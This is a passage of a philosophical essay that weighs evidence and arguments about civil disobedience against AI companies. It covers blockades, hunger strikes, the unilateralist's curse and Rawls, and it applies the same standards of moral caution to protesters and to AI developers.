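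Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, isolated the effect of obstruction more carefully. They gave 1,698 people in Germany a news story about a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park, and in another they blocked the adjacent street. Blocking the street lowered average support for the action from 8.0 to 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 11, but did not significantly change support for the protesters' demands, feelings about other climate groups or voting intentions. The participants were volunteers who leaned left, though the pattern was much the same among right-leaning voters and regular drivers.

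Real news coverage had a slightly better effect in Britain. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt and a collaborator describe preliminary results from a randomised trial that used 100 real articles about disruptive protests. They compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none. Readers' support for three environmental policies was 3% higher than the 47% baseline, but the share who called themselves environmentalists was 5% lower than the 54% baseline. (It's unclear from the write-up whether these differences are in percentage points.) Readers were also more likely to name the environment as one of the country's top problems, but their concern about climate change wasn't measurably different.

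Other studies also suggest that people can dislike protesters without turning against their cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 and 511 participants. In the second, extreme protests reduced support for the activists but made people more concerned about climate change than moderate protests did. There is also some evidence for the radical flank effect. *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026), by the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate activism, cites polls taken before and after a wave of Just Stop Oil protests, in which support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose by about three percentage points. Polls like these can't rule out other causes as well as an experiment can.

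Public support also depends on who is protesting. In *Public Support for Pro-environment and Environment-Critical Movements*, De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem (2025) presented 2,528 Dutch people with protests by either farmers or climate activists. Disruption generally reduced support for both groups, but farmers got more support for the same actions. The public might similarly judge a retired computer science teacher more kindly than a young activist, though nobody has tested this.

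Hunger strikes may carry less risk than blockades. Joly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people thought better of a rebel group after reading that it used demonstrations or hunger strikes, while blockades and sit-ins had no significant effect. If the same holds for AI protesters, Callender chose a better tactic than Kaufmyn did.

Experiments like these measure what people say minutes after reading something. To estimate how protests affect votes, economists have compared places where it rained on the day of a protest, which keeps people at home, with places where it stayed dry. *Do protests work?*, a review of five such studies by someone who had donated to PauseAI US, estimates that the 2009 Tea Party rallies produced about 12.6 extra Republican votes per protester. It excludes a study of the Black Lives Matter protests from its pooled estimate because rainfall a month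 before those protests seemed to predict votes nearly as well. Violent protests in the 1960s backfired. All of these protests were large and nationwide, so they are a poor guide to what a few people at one door can do.

### The little that is known about AI protests

No published study seems to have measured how an AI protest affected public opinion, so we have only impressions. For example, Tadepalli (2026) complains in *The pro-Anthropic protest* that the crowd outside Anthropic in November was too friendly to the company. Some signs carried inside jokes, and one reminded Anthropic of what it had said about not pushing the frontier. Tadepalli may be right that this made the protest look to reporters like a family squabble, but this is only one person's opinion about a single protest.

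Opposition to data centres has had more visible results. Fortune (2026) cites a count of 142 demonstrations in 42 American states in July, and Raw Story's *Industry giants panicking as opposition to AI intensifies with unprecedented speed* says local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in a year. People can legally oppose a data centre through planning hearings and elections. The effect on extinction risk is less clear, because a company that can't build in one county may build in another.

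People who share the protesters' fears also seem to doubt that lawbreaking helps. Pho describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the problem is and how open they are to drastic measures. Some may be timid or object to lawbreaking on principle, but many probably accept a high *p* and think *r* is tiny or negative. Deferring to AI researchers about *p* wouldn't settle these advocates' disagreement with Stop AI.

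Experiments on climate protests could understate or overstate the effect of AI protests. Most people already have an opinion about climate change, so one more news story may have little effect, while a story about a blockade at OpenAI might be the first a reader hears of extinction from AI. That reader might look into the subject or might permanently dismiss it as a concern of cranks.

### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

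With 8 billion lives at stake, the formula can seem to justify far too much. At 90% and an *r* of one in a billion, a protester expects to save 7.2 lives, so the formula would favour killing one person if that had the same effect on the risk. Deferring to the 5% median avoids this result, but not if *r* is three in a billion. If *V* also includes future generations, say ten million billion people, an act that removes a millionth of a billionth of the risk is worth half a life even at 5%, and something as minor as shouting at a passing engineer might have that much effect.

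Philosophers call a version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to bring him an immense reward tomorrow. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

Protesters may answer that 5% is far higher than the chance that a mugger has magic powers. It is, but 5% is only *p*, the chance of the catastrophe. The chance that this particular blockade prevents it is *p* × *r*, and 5% of a billionth is one in 20 billion.

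Small probabilities are often worth acting on. If your vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the result matters a great deal to a hundred million people, voting is a sensible use of half an hour. But you know how votes turn into results and that voting for a candidate doesn't help the opponent. Rosa doesn't know how blockades would lead to the result she wants, or whether they would help the other side.

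Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy man in his fifties would die within a day. Such a rule would let us dismiss Rosa's calculation, but critics of protesters shouldn't want it, because it would also excuse nearly everyone who builds AI. If a thousand engineers each add one in 100,000 to the chance of extinction, each may ignore their own share, although together they have added about 1%.

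The most convincing reply is that the evidence on protest is too imprecise for this calculation. Suppose Rosa thinks that her blockade will either lower or raise the risk by a billionth. If she is 51% sure it will lower it, the average value of *r* is two in 100 billion, and at a *p* of 5% the expected benefit is worth $80,000. At 50.5% it is worth $40,000, and at 49% the blockade does $80,000 of expected harm. With costs of $50,000, her decision would depend on whether she was 50.5% or 51% sure, and studies of protest can't support a distinction that fine.

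So premise 5 holds for most blockades of AI companies so far because they do real harm to other people, and the protesters have no good evidence that the benefit is even positive. A *p* of 5% or 10% isn't enough to establish the premise, since a blockade with a reliably positive *r* could do more good than harm at either figure. Raising *p* to 90% wouldn't make up for the lack of evidence about *r*, but gathering that evidence might, and protesters could help by polling people before and after they act.

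### Moral caution for protesters

Not every philosopher would decide this by adding up lives and dollars. Matheson (2016), in *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends a principle for people who aren't sure whether an action is wrong. It applies once you have considered the morality of doing something in your particular circumstances, and it says that you shouldn't do it if both of these conditions hold:

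1. You ought to believe that doing it is a serious moral wrong, or ought to suspend judgment about whether it is.
2. You know that refraining from it is not morally wrong.

The first "ought" is about what your evidence supports, so you can't escape the principle by stubbornly holding on to your belief. *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, a later defence of the principle, gives the example of Vlad, who is crushing old cars at a junkyard. His friend Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into the next car. Another friend, Marco, is quite sure she hasn't. Vlad should suspend judgment about whether the girl is in the car, and he knows that waiting isn't wrong. It would therefore be wrong for him to crush the car, even if it turns out to be empty.

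The principle that Cosker-Rowland discusses is stricter than moral caution, since it forbids any act that you aren't justified in believing permissible. Both principles forbid Penny, the police officer who can't rule out a cleaner behind the targets, from shooting. Moral caution does so because she knows that she may hold her fire. But Matheson explicitly denies that an act is permissible only if you are justified in thinking so. Sometimes every option may be seriously wrong, and then moral caution doesn't apply.

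A protester may be unable to decide whether a blockade is wrong. If the blockade is an hour-long chain on a closed office, the first condition probably fails, because this would be a fairly minor wrong even if it was unjustified. The stricter principle would still forbid it, which seems too strict for minor wrongs. Locking an exit while people are inside or keeping hundreds of people from their work for weeks would be far more serious. A protester who doesn't know whether such a blockade would help, and who sees thoughtful people disagree about whether it is permissible, should at least suspend judgment about it, so the first condition holds.

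The protester may deny the second condition. Someone who stands by while a child drowns isn't innocent, and people who expect AI to kill everyone feel that they are in the same position. If doing nothing may itself be a serious wrong, the principle doesn't tell them to stay at home.

But Rosa could skip the blockade and still picket from the sidewalk, lobby legislators or support Callender. To reject the second condition, she has to think that someone who spends the day doing those things may be acting wrongly by leaving the door unlocked. That is hard to believe when nobody can say whether locking it makes a catastrophe more or less likely. It would be easier to believe if lawful protest had plainly failed and good studies showed that blockades worked. Even then, the principle would only stop forbidding the blockade, and Rosa would still need a positive case for it.

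A more troubling objection is that moral caution seems to imply that people who were ahead of their time acted wrongly. *Applying Moral Caution* considers a man who wants to marry a woman of another race, in a society whose moral experts are divided over whether that is seriously wrong. Staying single is surely permissible, so under the principle he shouldn't marry her. One reply is to accept this and blame the society's bad thinking. Another is to weaken the principle so that it applies only if refraining requires no significant moral sacrifice from the person who refrains. The principle also doesn't apply if the man can attribute his opponents' opinions to something other than good judgment, such as prejudice.

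AI protesters often compare themselves to the people who sat at segregated lunch counters, but these replies help the AI protesters much less. Giving up one tactic isn't like giving up a marriage. Money may explain why some people at AI companies oppose blockades, but not why people who fear extinction as much as the protesters do also oppose them.

### Moral caution for developers

The principle applies only to people who have considered whether what they are doing is wrong, and leading AI companies can hardly deny that the question has come up. Pho (2026) reports in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* that Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

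A developer who accepts a risk of about 10% may still fall under the first condition. *Applying Moral Caution* says that an action isn't risky enough for the principle if it is 89% likely to be permissible, but the developer's 90% is the probability that building the system won't kill anyone, which is different from the probability that building it is permissible. If you point a gun with ten chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pull the trigger, there is a 90% chance that nobody dies, but you have almost certainly done something wrong. The developer has to ask whether it is seriously wrong to *expose* everyone to a 10% risk of death. Many thoughtful people say that it is, so he should at least suspend judgment.

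The second condition also seems to hold, since it is ordinarily permissible not to build a more powerful AI system. So, under the principle, he shouldn't build it.

His best reply is that stopping may be seriously wrong too. If a careful company stops, a careless one may build the same system with fewer safeguards, and the careful one will have lost its influence over how others behave. Delay could also mean more deaths, because about 60 million people die every year and advanced AI might help cure some of the diseases that kill them. If this is right, the developer has no option he knows to be innocent, so moral caution gives him no reason to prefer stopping.

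This argument has the same form as the protester's argument about the riverbank and deserves the same scrutiny. The developer has options besides carrying on and doing nothing. He could work on safety without training a more powerful model, or press for rules that would also bind his rivals. His claim that his company makes the world safer by taking part depends on the sign of *r*, which is as doubtful here as it is for a blockade, because one more strong competitor may make everybody hurry. Every company can also say that its rivals are more reckless, and they can't all be right.

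The appeal to medical progress at least allows a rough comparison. Suppose a year's delay let researchers lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. That would save 80 million lives in expectation, more than the number of people who die in a year from all causes. If the delay lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 8 million in expectation, and a large enough medical benefit could outweigh that. So this reply is serious when it comes from a developer who has good reason to think that waiting wouldn't make AI much safer, but it isn't available to one who merely prefers not to wait.

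Moral caution therefore counts more heavily against the developer than against someone who chains the doors of a closed office. Both can argue that refraining might itself be wrong, but only the developer's action might kill everyone. The principle doesn't imply, however, that anyone else may stop him. *Applying Moral Caution* argues similarly that even if caution forbids you to eat meat, it doesn't follow that legislators should ban it, because a ban is controversial too.

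In the junkyard case, most people would let Lola push Vlad's hand away from the controls even if there were only a one in twenty chance that her daughter was in the car. This suggests that a 5% risk can be enough to justify using some force against the person about to impose it. But Lola's push stops the machine, while a blockade of one office leaves the companies' models running in data centres elsewhere. A protester who claims Lola's justification has to show that the blockade would do more than obstruct that office.

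## Acting alone and imposing costs on people who disagree

Suppose Rosa now puts the risk of extinction at 10% and has found decent evidence that a blockade would lower it. Her judgment is reasonable. But many other people share her fears and could chain the same door, and nearly all of them have decided not to. They disagree with her about blockades rather than AI, which gives her a further reason to hold back.

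### Why the keenest person decides for everyone

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, thinking that they could do little harm and would give him something to hunt. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits and hadn't, but their restraint didn't prevent the damage. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate the **unilateralist's curse**. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, and each relies on their own judgment, it will be taken more often than it should be.

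Something similar happens at auctions. If ten bidders make honest guesses at what a painting is worth, the one who guesses highest gets it and has probably paid too much. As more people guess independently, the average tends to get closer to the truth, but the highest guess tends to get further above it. When anyone can act alone, whether the act happens depends on the highest guess, whereas a majority vote would make it depend on the middle one. For a blockade, the guess is about how much good it would do, so Rosa may be pessimistic about AI and still make the highest guess.

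If each of *N* people has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them will do it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each of five people has an independent 10% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty people it is 88%. If the five decided by majority vote instead, at least three would have to make the mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.9%.

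The problem in this example comes only from letting one favourable judgment outweigh four unfavourable ones, since nobody is selfish or leans towards acting. If the act is good, letting any one of the five do it works very well, because the chance that all five will wrongly reject it is one in 100,000.

### Three ways to conform

Bostrom and colleagues propose a **principle of conformity**. Under this principle, someone acting for the common good in a situation like this should become less willing to act alone, to the point where the group would act as often as it should if everyone did the same. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

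People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, but those who could take the same step may not know of one another, and talking doesn't always produce agreement. The sceptics and worried experts who argued about AI for eight weeks hardly changed their minds.

Rosa can also correct her own estimate of the blockade by considering only the case in which her decision matters. Suppose that she and four others could each lock the door, that half of such acts do good, and that each person judges them correctly 90% of the time. Her own favourable judgment makes the odds 9 to 1 that the blockade would do good. But if any of the others agrees, that person will lock the door anyway, so her decision matters only if all four have judged against it. Each of their judgments divides the odds by nine, which leaves odds of 1 to 729, or a chance of about 0.14%, that the blockade would do good.

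Ash could trust her own answer in the logic team because her vote counted only when two teammates agreed with her, whereas Rosa's chain makes a difference only when nobody agrees with Rosa.

Real people can rarely do this calculation, because they don't know how many others could act or how reliable they are. The third method therefore changes who decides and leaves Rosa's beliefs alone. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the curse, because tall people are no more likely than others to favor blockades. More sensibly, people can obey existing laws and customs that prevent lone action, or hold a vote and abide by it. If they can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if the majority would approve.

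This differs from the deference in premise 3. Rosa could keep an estimate of 90%, think everyone else badly mistaken, and still accept that the decision isn't hers to make.

### Which protests fit the model

The arithmetic assumes that several people can each act alone, that all of them want what is best for everyone, and that the act is worth the same whoever does it. It also assumes that their errors are independent. If five protesters all take their opinion from one friend, the chance of a mistaken act is 10% rather than 41%. A group that thinks alike is therefore less subject to the curse than five strangers, although nobody in the group will notice if the friend is wrong.

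A sit-in fits this description only partly. When more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic in November 2026, four blocked the doors, and the others had no veto. One of the four, Reichstadter, had chained OpenAI's door the year before, which shows that the same keen person can act repeatedly. But Pho reports that police had put the four in handcuffs by 2:30 that afternoon and then formed a wall around the entrance. The blockade soon ended, and the company could carry on as before. The value of a sit-in also depends on who takes part, since a thousand people in a doorway send a different message from four.

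The model fits the movement's *reputation* much better. One badly judged sit-in can make everyone who worries about AI look unhinged, including people who advised against it and can't undo it. Rosa should therefore give particular weight to the judgment of people who fear extinction as much as she does but still think the blockade is a mistake. They don't want to protect the company, and they would share the damage to the movement's reputation.

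A hunger strike is a weaker example of acting alone in a way that burdens people who disagree. Anyone can start one, but the company can still refuse the demands, and the pressure on it depends on who is suffering. A strike that ends in death is an exception, because the death can't be reversed and someone else might imitate the strike.

Violence fits the model almost perfectly, because an attacker needs nobody's agreement and a death is permanent. On April 10, 2026, someone attacked Altman's home with a firebomb. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that police were investigating whether the accused man had help. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had set a date for his preliminary hearing, so no court had yet decided whether he did it.

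A great many people could also do such a thing. Suppose 100,000 people fear extinction from AI, and each has an independent one in 10,000 chance of deciding that killing an executive would help. At least one of them will almost certainly decide that it would. A movement of that size can't rely on its members' judgment, however good it is. It needs a rule against violence that people follow whatever they think the risk is.

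### Whether history counts against conformity

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read them presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among those people. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own principle of conformity and concede that conformity might not have made history go better. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also admitted that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing.

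They reply that we may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget the rest, and that Ellsberg might have won the vote if it had included the public. The 2013 version adds that lone innovators may have been lucky, and that their successes may amount to one winning bet on science rather than thousands of separate ones. People often cite our survival of every earlier technology as evidence that we will survive AI, but that evidence is weaker than it looks if those survivals were a single lucky bet.

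Another reply is that people in the past were already too obedient, so the curse usefully offset this. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this point to object to a general principle of conformity. It argues that people who might act alone still face prison, lawsuits, lost jobs and the disapproval of their friends, and that such a principle would only add to the pressure. The essay cites Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler among those who did great good by acting alone, and it urges people who want restraint to point to specific harms.

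The objection is partly right, as the five-person example shows. Suppose nine in ten people who think an act is good are too afraid of punishment to do it. The chance that somebody does the harmful act then falls from 41% to 5%, but the chance that somebody does a good one falls from near certainty to 38%. If good and harmful acts are equally common and matter equally, these five people need encouragement rather than a principle of conformity. Punishment may be enough restraint when few people could act, but not when thousands could. With 100 people, the same fear still leaves a 63% chance that somebody does the harmful act.

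Tubman and Schindler are also poor guides to Rosa's case, because the people who opposed them weren't making honest mistakes about the common good. A comment below the essay makes a similar point about Galileo and Ellsberg. In the model, everyone wants a good outcome but disagrees about how to get it. That describes Rosa's disagreement with other frightened people quite well, but it fits her disagreement with a company less well, since the company also wants to make money.

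Armstrong accepts the argument in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger. Likewise, investors can back a businesswoman whose idea most people think worthless, and society gains from having many people like her even if most fail. Armstrong would reserve the warning for small chances of enormous harm, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he says future AI fits all three descriptions.

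By that test, the unilateralist's curse is a modest problem when protesters blockade an office. Trespass law, the police and the courts exist to stop people from closing someone else's business on their own judgment, and they did so promptly in both San Francisco blockades. No comparable system checks a decision to train a model that might kill everyone.

### When one company builds and the others hold back

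The calculation applies to companies as well as protesters. If five companies can train a system that is in fact too dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe enough, the chance that at least one trains it is again 41%. This assumes that nobody gains by acting, which is generous to the companies. If the prospect of profit raises each company's chance of error to 20%, the chance that at least one trains the system rises to 67%.

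A developer whose rivals have all held back should therefore ask why. On the earlier assumptions, if four equally good judges disagree with him, the chance that he is right is about one in 730. Real companies share staff and ideas, so four refusals don't amount to four independent judgments, but he should still give them more weight than his own reassuring calculations. Armstrong similarly argued that large technology companies in general shouldn't rely on their first judgment of a product, because they can release it to so many people at once that regulators may act too late.

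If the developer's rivals aren't holding back, his decision matters less than it does in the model, but the companies could change that by agreeing to stop together. In 1974 American microbiologists suspended work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines.

An agreement like that is itself vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, which also applies when one person can spoil something that needs everybody. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a veto in the United Nations Security Council. A pause in AI development needs every leading company to take part, so the company most confident of its own safety can end the pause for all of them.

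The developer is acting legally, and one proposed way to conform is to obey existing institutions. But Bostrom and colleagues recommend this only where the curse would disappear if everyone obeyed. If everyone obeyed trespass law, there would be no lone blockades. But if the law lets each company decide for itself whether a system is safe enough, every company can obey it and the most optimistic one will still build. The rule therefore excuses neither Rosa's chain nor the developer's model.

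A vote among the companies would not settle the matter either. Most people who thought advanced AI too dangerous never started a company to build it, so they would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues notice this problem with limiting a vote to those able to act, and they also consider giving a vote to everyone affected, which here means everyone alive. The 2013 version warns that deferring to your peers can strengthen a group that is already powerful, such as a criminal cartel whose bosses might otherwise desert it. An employee with evidence that a model is dangerous has the same problem as Ellsberg, because her colleagues might vote for silence when the public would want to know.

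### Rawls on who decides

Rosa would owe something to the people she obstructs even if she were right and no one else could lock the door. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls treats civil disobedience as a way of speaking to the people it affects. He defines it as an open, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. In his view, protesters appeal to principles of justice that most citizens already accept and ask them to see that those principles are being violated. They may break a law they don't object to, such as the law against trespass, and they accept the penalty to show that they are sincere.

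Kaufmyn fits much of this description. The chain fits it less well, because Rawls thinks interfering with other people's liberties obscures the message. He also distinguishes civil disobedience from militant action, which tries to force change without persuading the majority. A protester who wants the office shut until the company gives in is militant in this sense. Rawls allows that militancy can be justified, but not as an appeal to fellow citizens in a nearly just society.

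People often object that letting anyone break the law when conscience requires it will lead to anarchy. Rawls answers that each person does have to decide for themselves, because nobody can transfer responsibility for their actions to a court, a legislature or anyone else. But he says they must decide by the principles that citizens share, not as they please, and they answer for the result. He compares this to science, where researchers manage without a final authority because each weighs the evidence by public standards.

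Rosa may therefore reach her own conclusion, but a scientist who ignored how other competent people interpreted the evidence would be misusing that freedom.

### A dispute about facts

Rawls thinks civil disobedience suits only some disputes. It works best against plain violations of basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote, because anyone can see them. He would normally rule it out for tax policy, since whether a tax is fair depends on speculative theories, statistics and hunches, which reasonable people interpret differently. Protesters in such disputes also struggle to convince others of their good faith. These objections apply at least as strongly to protests over extinction from AI. Nearly everyone already agrees that killing everybody would be wrong, and appealing to their sense of justice can't help them judge whether AI will do it.

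The philosopher Ronald Dworkin reached a similar conclusion in the 1980s about protests against new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, arguing that breaking the law over an issue of this kind is very hard to justify. He wanted a theory that judged disobedience by the kind of conviction behind it, so that people could apply it without first agreeing about the missiles. *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*, a reply to his essay of the same name, shares that aim but rejects his conclusion. The precedent is close because both sides of the missile debate wanted to avoid nuclear war but disagreed about whether the missiles made it more likely.

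The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* suggests that Rawls's limits on civil disobedience are too narrow, since people may also have good reason to disobey for the sake of security or other values. *Disaggregating Political Authority*, by contrast, argues that his theory is, if anything, too permissive.

AI protesters can bring their case closer to the kind Rawls had in mind by replacing the forecast that AI will kill us all with the claim that no company may expose everyone to a serious risk of death without their agreement. This is a claim about justice, and it requires only a serious risk, not a probable catastrophe. A protester who relies on it can accept an estimate of 10%, or even the researchers' 5%, and lose very little of the argument.

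The new complaint still has to meet Rawls's other conditions. Protesters must have tried lawful appeals in good faith and failed, and a protester in San Francisco can vote, publish and lobby. People in Kenya or Peru have no vote on what American companies build, which strengthens the complaint but doesn't make a Californian their representative. Rawls also asks protesters to consider what would happen if every group with an equally good case did the same. If Rosa may shut an office because of her own forecast of disaster, so may someone who sincerely expects a vaccine to kill millions.

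Protesters impose burdens on people who haven't agreed to them. In autumn 2021, for instance, policing the climate group Insulate Britain's road blockades cost more than £4 million. In *The Epistemic Dimensions of Civil Disobedience*, Bryan (2023) argues that protesters therefore owe their fellow citizens reasonable steps to check that their claims are true, and that they owe more checking as the burdens grow. Bryan says they should consult respected experts without ignoring dissenters, and talk to people who see things differently. Protesters can meet this standard and still be wrong, because it concerns how they formed their beliefs.

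Rosa passes easily. Tom may pass too, because Bryan lets members of a group divide the work of checking, as long as they never hand it over completely and stay ready to object or leave. Urgency weakens the duty to check when there is no time, as when a war is about to start. But Bryan denies that it excuses climate protesters, who have had years to check, and it doesn't excuse people who have feared AI for years either. The same reasoning applies beyond protesters, so a developer who exposes other people to danger owes them at least as much checking as a protester who makes them late for work.

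### A risk that nobody agreed to

Critics of the blockade object that it forces one person's estimate on everyone else. An engineer who puts the risk at 0.1% loses a day's work because Rosa puts it higher. Protesters reply that developers force their own estimate on far more people, since they never asked the world's 8 billion people whether they would accept the danger.

A demand for everyone's consent, taken literally, would forbid nearly everything. You don't get the consent of the pedestrians along your route before you drive to work. People tolerate the danger from traffic because it is small, because most of them also benefit from it, because voters can change the rules, and because insurance can compensate many of those who get hurt. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate and no voters to change the rules. The danger isn't small either, even on the developer's estimate. Traffic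 kills roughly one American in 9,000 each year, so a 0.1% chance of extinction exposes each person to about the same risk of death as nine years of traffic. The developer runs the same risk as everyone else, but he has accepted it in return for a salary and shares.

The protesters are right that the company has no general permission to take this risk, but that doesn't entitle them to obstruct everyone in the building. Someone who gambles with your life is in a poor position to complain that you made him wait an hour. The receptionist and the cleaner aren't taking that gamble, so their complaint is as good as it would be against any other blockade. The permanent ban the protesters want could also deprive sick people of treatments that AI might have found, and those people haven't agreed to the ban either.

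No policy on AI has everyone's consent, so both sides have a reason to accept a joint decision. Until there is one, it matters which side's mistake people could correct. They can end a pause that turns out to be foolish, although that won't help those who died waiting for a cure, but they may not get another chance to decide if building AI turns out to be the mistake. This favours waiting, whether the estimated risk of extinction is 10% or 90%.

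The complaint that a protester is forcing her own estimate on other people is fair if her case depends on a 90% risk of extinction. If she argues from 10%, which is near the middle of experts' estimates, she is asking other people to take seriously a risk that many of them already acknowledge.

### An order of protests

How far disagreement should restrain an act depends on whom the act burdens, whether anyone can undo it, and whether other people can still decide the question for themselves. The table orders some acts from least to most restrained.

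| Act | Who bears the cost | Can anyone undo it? | Can others still decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting or a lawful march | Mostly the protester | Yes | Yes |
| Hunger strike | Mostly the striker | Yes, until lasting injury or death | Yes, under some moral pressure |
| Brief blockade of a closed office | Police, courts and the movement's reputation | Mostly | Yes |
| Long blockade of a working office | Employees and other people in the building | Partly | Only once the blockade ends |
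| Destroying equipment | Owners, workers and customers | Only at great expense | Not about what was destroyed |
| Violence against people | The victims | No | No |
| Training a system that may kill everyone | Everyone | Perhaps not | Perhaps never again |

Rosa may vote or march based on her own reading of the arguments, without anyone's permission. A hunger striker doesn't need permission either, but has a personal reason to take the experts seriously, since it would be terrible to ruin your health over a danger you had overestimated ninefold.

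When her protest burdens other people, Rosa should use the lower estimate of extinction risk that takes account of disagreement, and she should also listen to people who share her fears but reject the tactic. Their doubts give her reason to reconsider an hour-long blockade of an empty office, and should normally rule out a week-long blockade of a full one unless she has evidence they haven't seen about what blockades achieve.

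Nobody should carry out the acts near the bottom of the table, such as smashing a data centre's machines or hurting someone, on their own judgment, whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%. Adjusting the estimate isn't enough, because these acts would impose one person's decision on people who had no say, and among thousands of frightened people somebody will always have a high enough estimate to think them worthwhile.

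The same restraint applies to developers, whose mistakes could do the most harm and be the hardest to correct. If four of five capable companies decline to train a system because they think it might kill everyone, the fifth should decline too, even if it puts the risk at only 0.1% and the law allows it to go ahead.
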